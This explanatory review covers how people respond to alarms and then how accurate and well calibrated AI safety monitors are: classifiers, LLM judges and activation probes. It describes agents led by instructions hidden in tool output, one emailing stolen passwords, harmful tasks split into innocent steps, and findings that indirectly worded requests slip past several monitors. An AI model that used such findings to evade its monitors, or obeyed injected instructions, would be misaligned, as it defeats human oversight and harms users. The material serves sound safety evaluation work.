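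The rules were still not worth using under the penalties the researchers had chosen. The false alarms added 122 units and the 26 missed entries added 260, for a total penalty of 382, compared with 320 for never raising an alarm. The rules would be worth using only if the penalty for a missed entry were more than about 20 times the penalty for a false alarm.

Two experienced oncologists then reviewed seven rules that the program had learned from the full data set. They found all seven easy to understand and six reasonable. One rule raised an alarm for a slight fever and somewhat reduced wellbeing. They thought this was too weak a reason and suggested a blood test for infection first. They wanted another rule to require nausea, fatigue or pain as well. Trojan and colleagues consider such advice about what to do after an alarm the experts' most valuable contribution, because the data contained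 too few alarms for a program to learn it.

Little is known about whether the editing improves predictions. The researchers cite an earlier study in which experts' changes to learned rules made no difference on the original test set but helped on a separate sample of patients. They could evaluate only one of the suggested edits on their own data. It added a condition to a rule, which raised the rule's precision and lowered its hit rate.

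## How do human operators respond to alarms and to probabilities?

The oncologists who reviewed the learned cancer rules were most useful in advising what staff should do after an alarm. Alarms don't prevent failures if nurses, pilots or analysts ignore them. Psychologists have studied when people ignore alarms, mostly in laboratory experiments where students monitor a simulated process while doing another task.

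### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* means getting on with other work while it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, suggested the distinction after students used a warning light to help sort items in a simulated factory. The students partly adjusted to how accurate the light was, but kept responding to it even when it carried no information.

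In theory, compliance should depend only on precision, and reliance only on the *negative predictive value*, the share of silent cases that are harmless. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, which happened in half of the trials.

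One group had no help, while the others had a voice alarm and knew beforehand what kind of mistakes it made. Over 80 trials, one alarm made no errors, one gave 32 false alarms but no misses, and one missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. In the table, d′ measures how well people separated failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they pressed the key.

| Alarm | Precision | d′ | Time to respond to a failure | Tracking error before any alarm |
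|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s | 131 |
| Perfect | 100% | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 98 |
| 32 false alarms | 56% | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 243 |
| 32 misses | 100% | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 182 |

(The study's text attaches the 131 to the perfect alarm and the 98 to no alarm, which contradicts its own conclusion that the perfect alarm probably helped. The table assumes that somebody swapped them.)

False alarms reduced compliance. Students who had many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they looked at the gauge first, compared with about 0.4 seconds in the other two alarm groups. The students with many false alarms still accepted 35% of them, and did worse overall than students with no alarm.

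False alarms reduced reliance too, which the theory doesn't predict. Students whose alarm gave false alarms could have ignored the gauge until it sounded, because silence always meant that nothing was wrong. But they tracked the ball much worse than students with the perfect alarm, even before anything had happened, so they were probably still checking the gauge. Misses made students watch the gauge more, as they should, but didn't slow the response when the alarm did sound.

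Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. That holds for their task, but they made misses easy to recover from. The students caught 95% of the failures that the alarm missed because they could read the gauge themselves, which nobody can do for a million cases a day. The alarm also sounded on 80% of the harmless trials, an extreme rate. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared milder settings. Student pilots complied less with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each, but their accuracy and flying were better.

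Another experiment supports the lopsided pattern. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each one. When 95% of the red cues were correct, a green cue made students more willing to answer "no target" than they were without a cue. When only 75% of the red cues were correct, green cues had no measurable effect, even though 90% of the green cues were correct in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues didn't alter the response to red ones.

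Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear misses more than false alarms, so any loss of trust makes them more vigilant. Another explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but it fits this experiment poorly because the students learned after every image whether they had been right. The students also gave the cues too little weight. Anyone who always obeyed the better cues would have been right about 92% of the time, while the students' combined judgement was equivalent to about 88%.

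### Probability matching

When only a quarter of alarms are true, many people respond to about a quarter of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995, *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

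*Probability matching*, or responding to alarms only as often as they are real, is a poor strategy however serious each kind of error is. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real, and the operator can't tell which. If missing a failure and responding to a false alarm are equally bad, ignoring every alarm gives 75 correct decisions, while responding to a random quarter gives about 62. If missing a failure is far worse, the operator should respond to all 100, because responding to a random quarter misses about 19 of the 25 real failures.

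*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found less matching than Bliss had. In the first experiment, 56 students inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing sums. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%. The researchers varied only the base rate, from about 5% to 82%, which produced precisions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The students practised on 100 containers and then learned the alarm's true figures.

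On average, the students responded to about 16% of alarms at the lowest precision and nearly all at the two highest. Most students did not match their response rate to the alarms' precision, though the averages made it look as if they did. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 3 responded to practically all, and 16 fell in between. The students in between tended to respond more often than matching would imply. At a precision of 50%, for example, they responded to 66% of alarms.

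Ignoring alarms because earlier ones were false is called the *cry-wolf effect*. It was often sensible in this experiment. Students lost two points for either kind of error, so whenever precision was below 50%, they scored highest by ignoring every alarm and doing more sums. Designers can't assume that operators who ignore alarms have misunderstood the system. The operators may weigh the two kinds of error differently, or their employer may reward them for the other task.

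### Letting people check

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check an alarm before acting. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could call up an image that showed whether a container was really faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do sums. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, most students checked nearly all of them, and none ignored almost all of them.

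| Precision of the alarm | Best expected score without checking | Correct responses to alarms with optional checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

The middle column is calculated by assuming that students ignore every alarm at low precision and obey every alarm at high precision. Of the alarms in the table, checking helped most at 30% precision, raising the share of correct responses by 25 percentage points. At 90% precision, students did slightly worse than if they had obeyed every alarm.

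Students with the three least precise alarms completed about 19% fewer sums than those who couldn't check. A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. This barely changed the pattern, and only three students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In a fourth experiment, the workload from other tasks did make a difference.

These results are encouraging for monitors of rare failures, but they come from sessions of under half an hour in which at least one alarm in ten was real and every check gave a definite answer. Reviewers may be less diligent when only one alarm in 5,000 is real, or when an hour's investigation may still leave them unsure.

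### Alarms with more than two levels

A *likelihood alarm* shows how probable a failure is, usually with a few colours instead of a number. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested one on people who were steering a cursor while judging whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. They found that such alarms can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the alarm helped people judge the numbers when steering was difficult, but didn't improve their steering.

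The clearest gains come from the simulated chemical plant. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared an on-off alarm, which was right 43% of the time, with a graded alarm that split the same alerts into red alarms (88% right) and yellow warnings (29% right). Students responded to about 70% of the on-off alarms, compared with 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They trusted the graded alarm more and did better at both tasks with it.

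*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), a follow-up with 44 students, added a version with another level. Each system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. About 29 of the 68 were real, and the students couldn't check any of the alerts.

| System | Alert | Number | Share that were real | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
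| On-off | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-level | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The three-level and four-level systems each count the green light for "no problem" as a level. Both led to fewer wrong decisions than the on-off alarm, and the four-level system led to the fewest. The improvement came from a drop in needless repairs. According to the table, students made about 22 with the on-off alarm, 10 with three levels and 9 with four. The number of faulty containers they let through, which matters more when a failure is rare and severe, didn't differ significantly between the systems.

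Students with four levels also acted on almost every red alert, most amber ones and practically no yellow ones, in effect turning the display back into an on-off alarm with a stricter threshold. *Do we really need more stages* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested that possibility directly. Both the four-level system and a stricter on-off alarm helped people tell faulty containers from good ones better than an ordinary on-off alarm that sounded readily. People using the stricter alarm missed the fewest failures, even though the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did.

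Probability matching helps to explain this odd result. In the earlier experiment, an alarm that sounded for every alert would catch 97% of the faulty containers with a precision of 43%. People who matched would act on 43% of those alarms and so catch about 42% of the faults. An alarm that sounded only for red and amber would catch 77% with a precision of 68%, and people who matched would catch about 52%. The first alarm would be far better if operators always acted on it. A threshold that is optimal under the cost-loss rule can therefore be too low for the people who receive the alarms.

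Other trials found no advantage for graded alarms. Wickens and Colcombe gave twelve student pilots a traffic display that looked further ahead than TCAS does, so its alerts were less certain. Adding a middle level between "conflict" and silence had no overall benefit; it sped up responses when the aircraft was easy to control and slowed them when it wasn't, roughly the reverse of what Sorkin's experiment would suggest. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, found that graded alarms had no advantage over on-off ones once checking became more costly.

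Overall, the extra information helped people most in deciding which alerts to ignore. People tended to respond to the lowest alert level as if there were no alert, so if a designer assigns many real failures to that level and expects operators to investigate some of them, they will probably investigate fewer than expected.

### Weather forecasts with probabilities

Colours still don't show operators the probability itself. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested the effect of showing people the number. Their participants ran an imaginary road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw the uncertainty in the forecast, and others got advice on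 whether to salt, much like a categorical warning.

People who saw the uncertainty information made better decisions overall. They salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have, and they trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people became reluctant to act, but less so if they had the uncertainty information.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn gave participants advice that produced more or fewer false alarms, with or without a probability of freezing. People trusted and followed the advice less when it produced many false alarms. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability improved both compliance and decisions. The benefit of adding a probability is the more useful finding for forecasters who can't do much about false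 alarms. A probability lets people see that a warning was reasonable even when nothing happened afterwards.

The salting task suits probabilities particularly well because participants knew both costs exactly, made the same decision many times, and saw the result each time. The freezing probabilities were much larger than 1 in 10,000, so these experiments can't show whether people would respond sensibly to a probability that small.

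### Do false tornado warnings make people ignore real ones?

About three quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms, so a strong cry-wolf effect should be easy to find. Using casualty records, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimate in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's recent false alarm ratio raises expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

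Surveys disagree about whether people are less likely to act on tornado warnings where false alarms are more common. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with a higher false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that turn out to be false) were less likely to have taken protective action. However, the actual ratio didn't predict residents' estimates of it, and those estimates didn't predict what they did. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual ratio and protective action. Residents who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

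The casualty study measures harm instead of asking people about their behaviour, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties. The effect is also likely to be stronger in the laboratory than outdoors. A student in the chemical plant experiment learned an alarm's precision from 100 containers in a row, while a household may get a few tornado warnings a year and never hear whether a tornado touched down nearby.

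### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff and security analysts are more like the students, because they get alarms all day. *Alarm fatigue* means that people respond less when alarms are too frequent, especially when most of them need no action.

Doctors who prescribe by computer get automatic alerts about allergies, drug interactions and doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. An override can be the right decision, so a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, although it is often cited as proof. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Karen Nanji and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged roughly half of the overrides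 appropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. They were right to dismiss the allergy alerts, which were mostly unnecessary, but usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. Plausibly, doctors got into the habit of dismissing allergy alerts and then did the same with kidney alerts, though the study can't establish this. A hospital that monitors only its override rate can't tell which alerts to remove and which to make harder to dismiss.

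The published evidence from security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's network, consists mostly of analysts' own reports. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives*. The figure in the title reflects how analysts describe their alarms, not a measured rate. In many of the alarms that analysts complained about, the rule had correctly detected its condition, but the cause was legitimate activity, such as an administrator running an unusual program.

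Air traffic controllers have the same problem. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes unjustified alarms from "nuisances", which are correct according to the system's settings but continue because the software hasn't detected that the controller is already handling the conflict. A more accurate sensor would not remove these nuisances. The monitor needs more information about the situation, or someone has to suppress the alarm once a person has taken charge.

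### Reasons, next actions and time

The analysts studied by Alahmadi and colleagues wanted alarms they could rely on and understand, with enough context to investigate. The 2024 study similarly argues that controllers need to know what an alarm is for and how reliable it is. The oncologists who edited the cancer rules wanted a next step. Designers can supply all of these with either a rule or a score, but the two require different work.

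When a rule triggers an alarm, an analyst can see which condition was met, for instance that a bank's leverage ratio was below 4.1%. With logistic regression, engineers can list how much each input contributed to the score. A boosted-tree model has no such list, so engineers need a further method, such as Shapley values, which divide the score among the inputs. The result describes how the model calculated its score but doesn't establish what has gone wrong.

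A rule's condition has a similar limit. When a rule fires, its condition has certainly been met, but the security alarms set off by administrators show that this may be little evidence that anything is wrong. The condition is useful in practice because it shows people where to look. In the chemical plant, students behaved so differently in the second experiment because they could inspect the container. They were given no explanation of why the alarm went off.

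Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from a model. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They improved the accuracy of person and model together no more than showing the model's confidence did.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) report a larger test, with 457 clinicians, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure and were right 73% of the time without AI help.

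| Help from a model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the model. In some of the biased cases they highlighted features unrelated to the lungs, but they didn't significantly reduce the harm. Both experiments tested diagnosis and classification, and people had to give an answer every time. Neither compared a score's explanation with the condition that triggered a rule, so they don't show which leads to better decisions about alarms.

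Explanations also take time to read. A pilot who hears "climb" from TCAS or ACAS X has a few seconds to respond and gets no explanation, while a nurse with four hours' warning of sepsis can look at the chart, examine the patient and order a test.

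## How accurate and how well calibrated are today's AI monitors?

A popular chatbot may have millions of conversations a day, too many for people to read. Its developers therefore depend on automatic monitors to pick out the few that a person should read, or to block a request before the model answers it. There are four main types of monitor.

| Type | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
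| Pattern or permission rule | Text, or the actions an AI system attempts | Match or no match |
| Safety classifier | A request, a reply or both | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a probability behind the word |
| LLM judge | Whatever its instructions include, often a whole conversation | A verdict, or a score such as 7 out of 10 |
| Activation probe | The monitored model's internal activations | A number from 0 to 1 |

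### Rules, classifiers, judges and probes

*Pattern rules* search for particular text, such as a string that looks like a password or a phrase common in known attacks. *Permission rules* apply to *agents*, which are AI systems that act through software tools. If an agent is allowed to read a customer database but not change it, any attempt to write to the database triggers the alarm.

A permission rule needs no examples of past failures, but a pattern rule catches only what its list of patterns covers. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes a program that writes pattern rules from simulated attacks on language models. Its first set of rules caught none of 50 new attacks, and a revised set caught 30. The rules also flagged 2 of 26 harmless prompts, or 7.7%, though with so few prompts the true rate could be from about 1% to 25%. The paper also reports some false positive rates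 of 0.5% or less, but those count each rule's check of each log entry separately. The 7.7% figure counts a prompt as a false alarm if any rule fires on it, which is closer to what a reviewer would experience.

*Safety classifiers*, or guard models, are language models trained further on text labelled safe or unsafe. Examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) with written instructions about what to look for. Developers can change its task by editing the instructions, but a judge as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of every conversation.

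A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on what it is asked to assess. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of agents at work. In some records, a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In others, the agent had read an email or other tool output with a harmful instruction hidden in it. Monitors that assessed the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the hidden instructions. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation instead scored 0.52 on the hidden instructions, barely better than chance.

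A monitor gets credit under AUROC for a flag at any point in the record, even after the agent has emailed stolen passwords to an attacker and the leak can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues therefore also checked whether the first flag came after the agent's first harmful step but before it completed the harmful goal. All the monitors did poorly at this on the split tasks.

An *activation probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model produces internally as it processes text. Because the model has to compute them anyway, the probe adds almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its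 Gemini models.

The simplest probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores over the whole text, so one harmful paragraph in a long document hardly changes the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or passage. Their best probes were about as accurate as an LLM judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

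The researchers also combined the probe with the LLM judge. The system allows requests with very low probe scores and flags those with very high scores. The LLM judge classifies the rest, about 8% of requests. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. The researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

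### From a verdict to a probability

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it calculates a number called a *logit* for every token it could write next. To get a probability from a safety classifier, engineers take the logits *z* for the two possible verdicts and ignore the rest:

p(unsafe) = e^(*z*unsafe) / (e^(*z*unsafe) + e^(*z*safe))

If the logits are 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is e^4 / (e^4 + e^1) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or 95%. The log-odds are the difference between the logits, which is 3 here, so engineers can treat the result like the output of a logistic regression.

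The 95% is the probability that the classifier would write "unsafe" if it had to choose between the two words. It equals the share of such cases that are really unsafe only if the classifier learned from a realistic mix, which is rarely so. For example, in *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples, half unsafe, and calculated its probabilities on the assumption that safe and unsafe text are equally common. If one interaction in a million were unsafe, King and Zeng's correction would subtract 13.8 from the log-odds, and a stated 95% would become about 1 in 50,000. Even that figure would be rough, because the training examples come from curated collections rather than a random sample of live traffic.

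A score that an LLM judge writes out, such as "80 out of 100", is even harder to interpret. The number may reflect how serious a failure would be, how closely the case resembles an example in the instructions, or a tendency to write round numbers. Engineers can find out what an 80 means only by collecting many cases with that score and counting the failures. Suppose a judge gives a score of 80 to 40% of failures and 1% of harmless cases. In a test set where half the cases are failures, 98% of the cases scored 80 are failures. In live traffic with one failure per million cases, about 1 in 25,000 of the cases scored 80 is a failure.

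Written scores also limit the choice of threshold. If a judge gives 8 or more out of 10 to 3% of harmless cases and 9 or more to 0.2%, no threshold will flag 1% of them. Pramod and colleagues average the scores from several runs, which produces values in between. Some safety classifiers have a related problem because nearly all their high scores are almost exactly 1. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had to place the threshold for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard within a hundred-millionth of 1. Rounding noise determined some of the verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests got a different verdict when the test was repeated.

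### Calibration of safety classifiers

The most thorough study of safety classifiers' calibration, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), is now two years old. It tested nine classifiers on 12 public data sets, using a version of expected calibration error that compares a classifier's confidence in its verdict ("safe" or "unsafe") with the share of verdicts that were right.

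| | Lowest average calibration error | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 14.4 percentage points | WildGuard |
| Replies | 11.4 percentage points | MD-Judge |

Several of the classifiers gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence and were wrong more often than that implies. Calibration error also varied widely between data sets. The original Llama Guard's was 9 points on one set of requests and 68 on another. WildGuard classified requests very well on a set of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but its calibration error there was 35 points. Even very good classification therefore doesn't show that a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated.

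Liu and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining. *Temperature scaling*, which divides both logits by the same constant, worked better for replies. *Contextual calibration*, which corrects for a classifier's tendency to favour one verdict even when the input has no content, worked better for requests and doesn't need labelled cases. The study left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

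Newer classifiers are still miscalibrated. Lek and colleagues report a calibration error of 8.75 points for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. They attribute LLaDA-Guard's lower error to its training. It learns which label better explains every word of the text, whereas most safety classifiers learn to predict only a one-word verdict and so can rely on a few suspicious phrases. The comparison comes from LLaDA-Guard's developers, and its figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024 because the data sets differ.

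A low calibration error in live traffic would not show that a monitor catches failures either. Because failures are rare, a classifier that confidently labeled every interaction safe would have a tiny calibration error while missing every failure, like the model that always predicted zero.

### The Jev test

Jev, a recent commercial model from TypeSafe AI, is a monitor built from the start to give calibrated probabilities. It takes the material to be judged and a list of questions, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), none of whom lists TypeSafe as an affiliation, tested it in September 2026 on 44 benchmarks with 7,193 items.

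The benchmarks cover ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's mistaken view to please them). Guo and colleagues ran five open models on the benchmark tasks and labelled each result with the benchmark's own scoring method, usually a fixed rule or an LLM judge. They then asked Jev whether each result showed the failure being tested.

Using a single yes-or-no question built from a template, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886 across the 31 benchmarks where the question applied. On 25 of these, Jev did better than both text length and a word-count classifier trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark. Questions tailored to each benchmark improved AUROC by only 0.006, which could be chance. This is consistent with Pramod and colleagues' finding that the judge's task matters, because the template already named the failure and Jev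 normally saw both the model's input and output.

Jev's calibration looked good or poor depending on how the researchers grouped the items.

| | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| All benchmarks pooled | 0.047 |
| Median within one benchmark | 0.168 |
| Median expected by chance from a perfectly calibrated monitor | 0.074 |

The third figure is above zero because the benchmarks average only about 160 items each, so observed failure rates differ from the true ones by chance. Pooling benchmarks can hide errors in opposite directions. If a monitor gives every item a 50% chance of failure on two equally large benchmarks, one with 30% failures and one with 70%, it is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 20 percentage points on each. On the median benchmark, Jev's average probability differed from the share of failures by 12.5 points. Installing a monitor in one product is like using it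 on a single benchmark, so 0.168 is the more relevant figure for a developer doing that.

Guo and colleagues also measured F1, a kind of average of precision and hit rate that is low if either is low. With a threshold of 0.5, Jev's median F1 was 0.706. Choosing the threshold using ten labelled items raised it to 0.793. The gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had validated. Where the labels followed from a known correct answer, or someone had checked the scoring method against human judgement, the ten-item threshold lowered F1 by 0.025. It is also hard to collect ten labelled items that include a failure when failures are rare. If one interaction in a million is a failure, ten chosen at random will almost certainly all be harmless.

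On one set of answers to harmful requests, Jev agreed with human labels about as well as the benchmark's usual LLM judge did, scoring 0.809 against 0.811 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Running Jev on the 19 benchmarks that use a paid LLM judge cost $0.30, compared with about $19 for the judges. Jev's accuracy was typically 79% over all decisions and 93% over the more confident half, so a developer could send the less confident half to a slower judge or a person.

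All five monitored models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, and larger models may fail in less obvious ways. Failures were also far more common than they would be in deployment. If half the items in a test are failures, a monitor with 79% precision and a 79% hit rate (an F1 of 0.79) has a false positive rate of 21%. On ten million harmless interactions, it would raise 2.1 million false alarms.

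### Comparing monitors with refusals

Most chatbots already refuse many harmful requests. A monitor that flags only those same requests adds little protection, so two studies in autumn 2026 compared monitors with the refusals of the models they protect.

Karne took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. A blunt version might demand a plan to rob an old lady, while the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbour. Google's Gemma-4-31B complied at least once in eight tries with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then set the threshold of each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives the results for the indirect versions.

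| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests it answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

Latent Guard compares a request's activations with those of known harmful and harmless requests. Every monitor caught requests that the model refused more often than ones it answered. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the requests when they were worded bluntly but only 15% when they were worded indirectly, so tests with blunt requests would hide the problem.

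The refused requests may have been more severe. To check this, Karne divided the requests into eight categories of harm. For the four safety classifiers together, the gap appeared in every category, with ratios from 1.1 to 1.9. This makes severity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because requests within a category can also differ in severity. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

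Further training closed most of the gap, but with a tradeoff between hits and false alarms. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, the model caught 98% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set but also flagged 16% of harmless indirect ones. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced the false alarm rate to 1.1% and the hit rate to 89%.

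In the same study, the thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. Raising the thresholds until they flagged 1% of LMSYS caused more misses. Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 requests above, up from 245. A developer who sets a threshold on one public data set should therefore expect a different alarm rate on live traffic.

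*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a model's refusals as a monitor, counting each refusal as a flag that the prompt is harmful. The researchers gave 15 models 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that the harmful ones looked more innocent and the harmless ones more alarming. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every other monitor's threshold to give the same number of false alarms as the refusals.

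| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 31% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard did best when the researchers read the activations just before the reply, but by then the activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Part of its lead also comes from the study counting refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as apologies. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were refusals in different words, or partial and sanitised answers. Latent Guard's true advantage over the model's own behaviour is therefore smaller than the table shows.

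The activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on new prompts from the same sources as their training data. Testing only on such prompts would not have revealed the original Latent Guard's weakness on the reworded prompts, where its median AUROC was 0.62, below the word-count classifier's 0.75.

Llama Guard 3 was the weakest monitor in Karne's table but one of the better ones in this study. The two studies used different harmful and harmless prompts, and the false positive rate was 1% in one and typically 4.5% in the other. A monitor's ranking in one test may not hold in others.

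### False alarms in production

Anthropic has published figures from live traffic for classifiers that guard against requests for help with weapons, such as biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first practical version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later system that combines probes with classifiers. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, but if dangerous requests are very rare, nearly all the refusals are false alarms and the refusal rate is close to the false positive rate. Both figures come from the developer and cover a narrow range of topics. A monitor for every kind of failure would probably raise more false alarms.

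Precision can be much better where failures are more common. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches AI agents inside a company and passes suspicious sessions to analysts. The analysts judged 34% of these alerts to be real problems, mostly exposed passwords and other credentials. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, typically by the company's own security testers, and 49% were false alarms. Two automatic stages filter the sessions before analysts see them, and leaks of credentials and other data are relatively common in the company's traffic, while other kinds of attack are very rare.

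### Ten million interactions a day

Suppose a chatbot has ten million interactions a day, ten of which are severe failures. A monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches nine of the failures. It also flags 1% of the rest, so reviewers get about 100,000 alarms a day, of which nine are real. The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, with the hit rate generously held at 90%.

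| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | Highest rate on LMSYS in Karne's test | 360,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1% | A common target in tests | 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.38% | Anthropic's 2025 figure | 38,000 | 1 in 4,200 |
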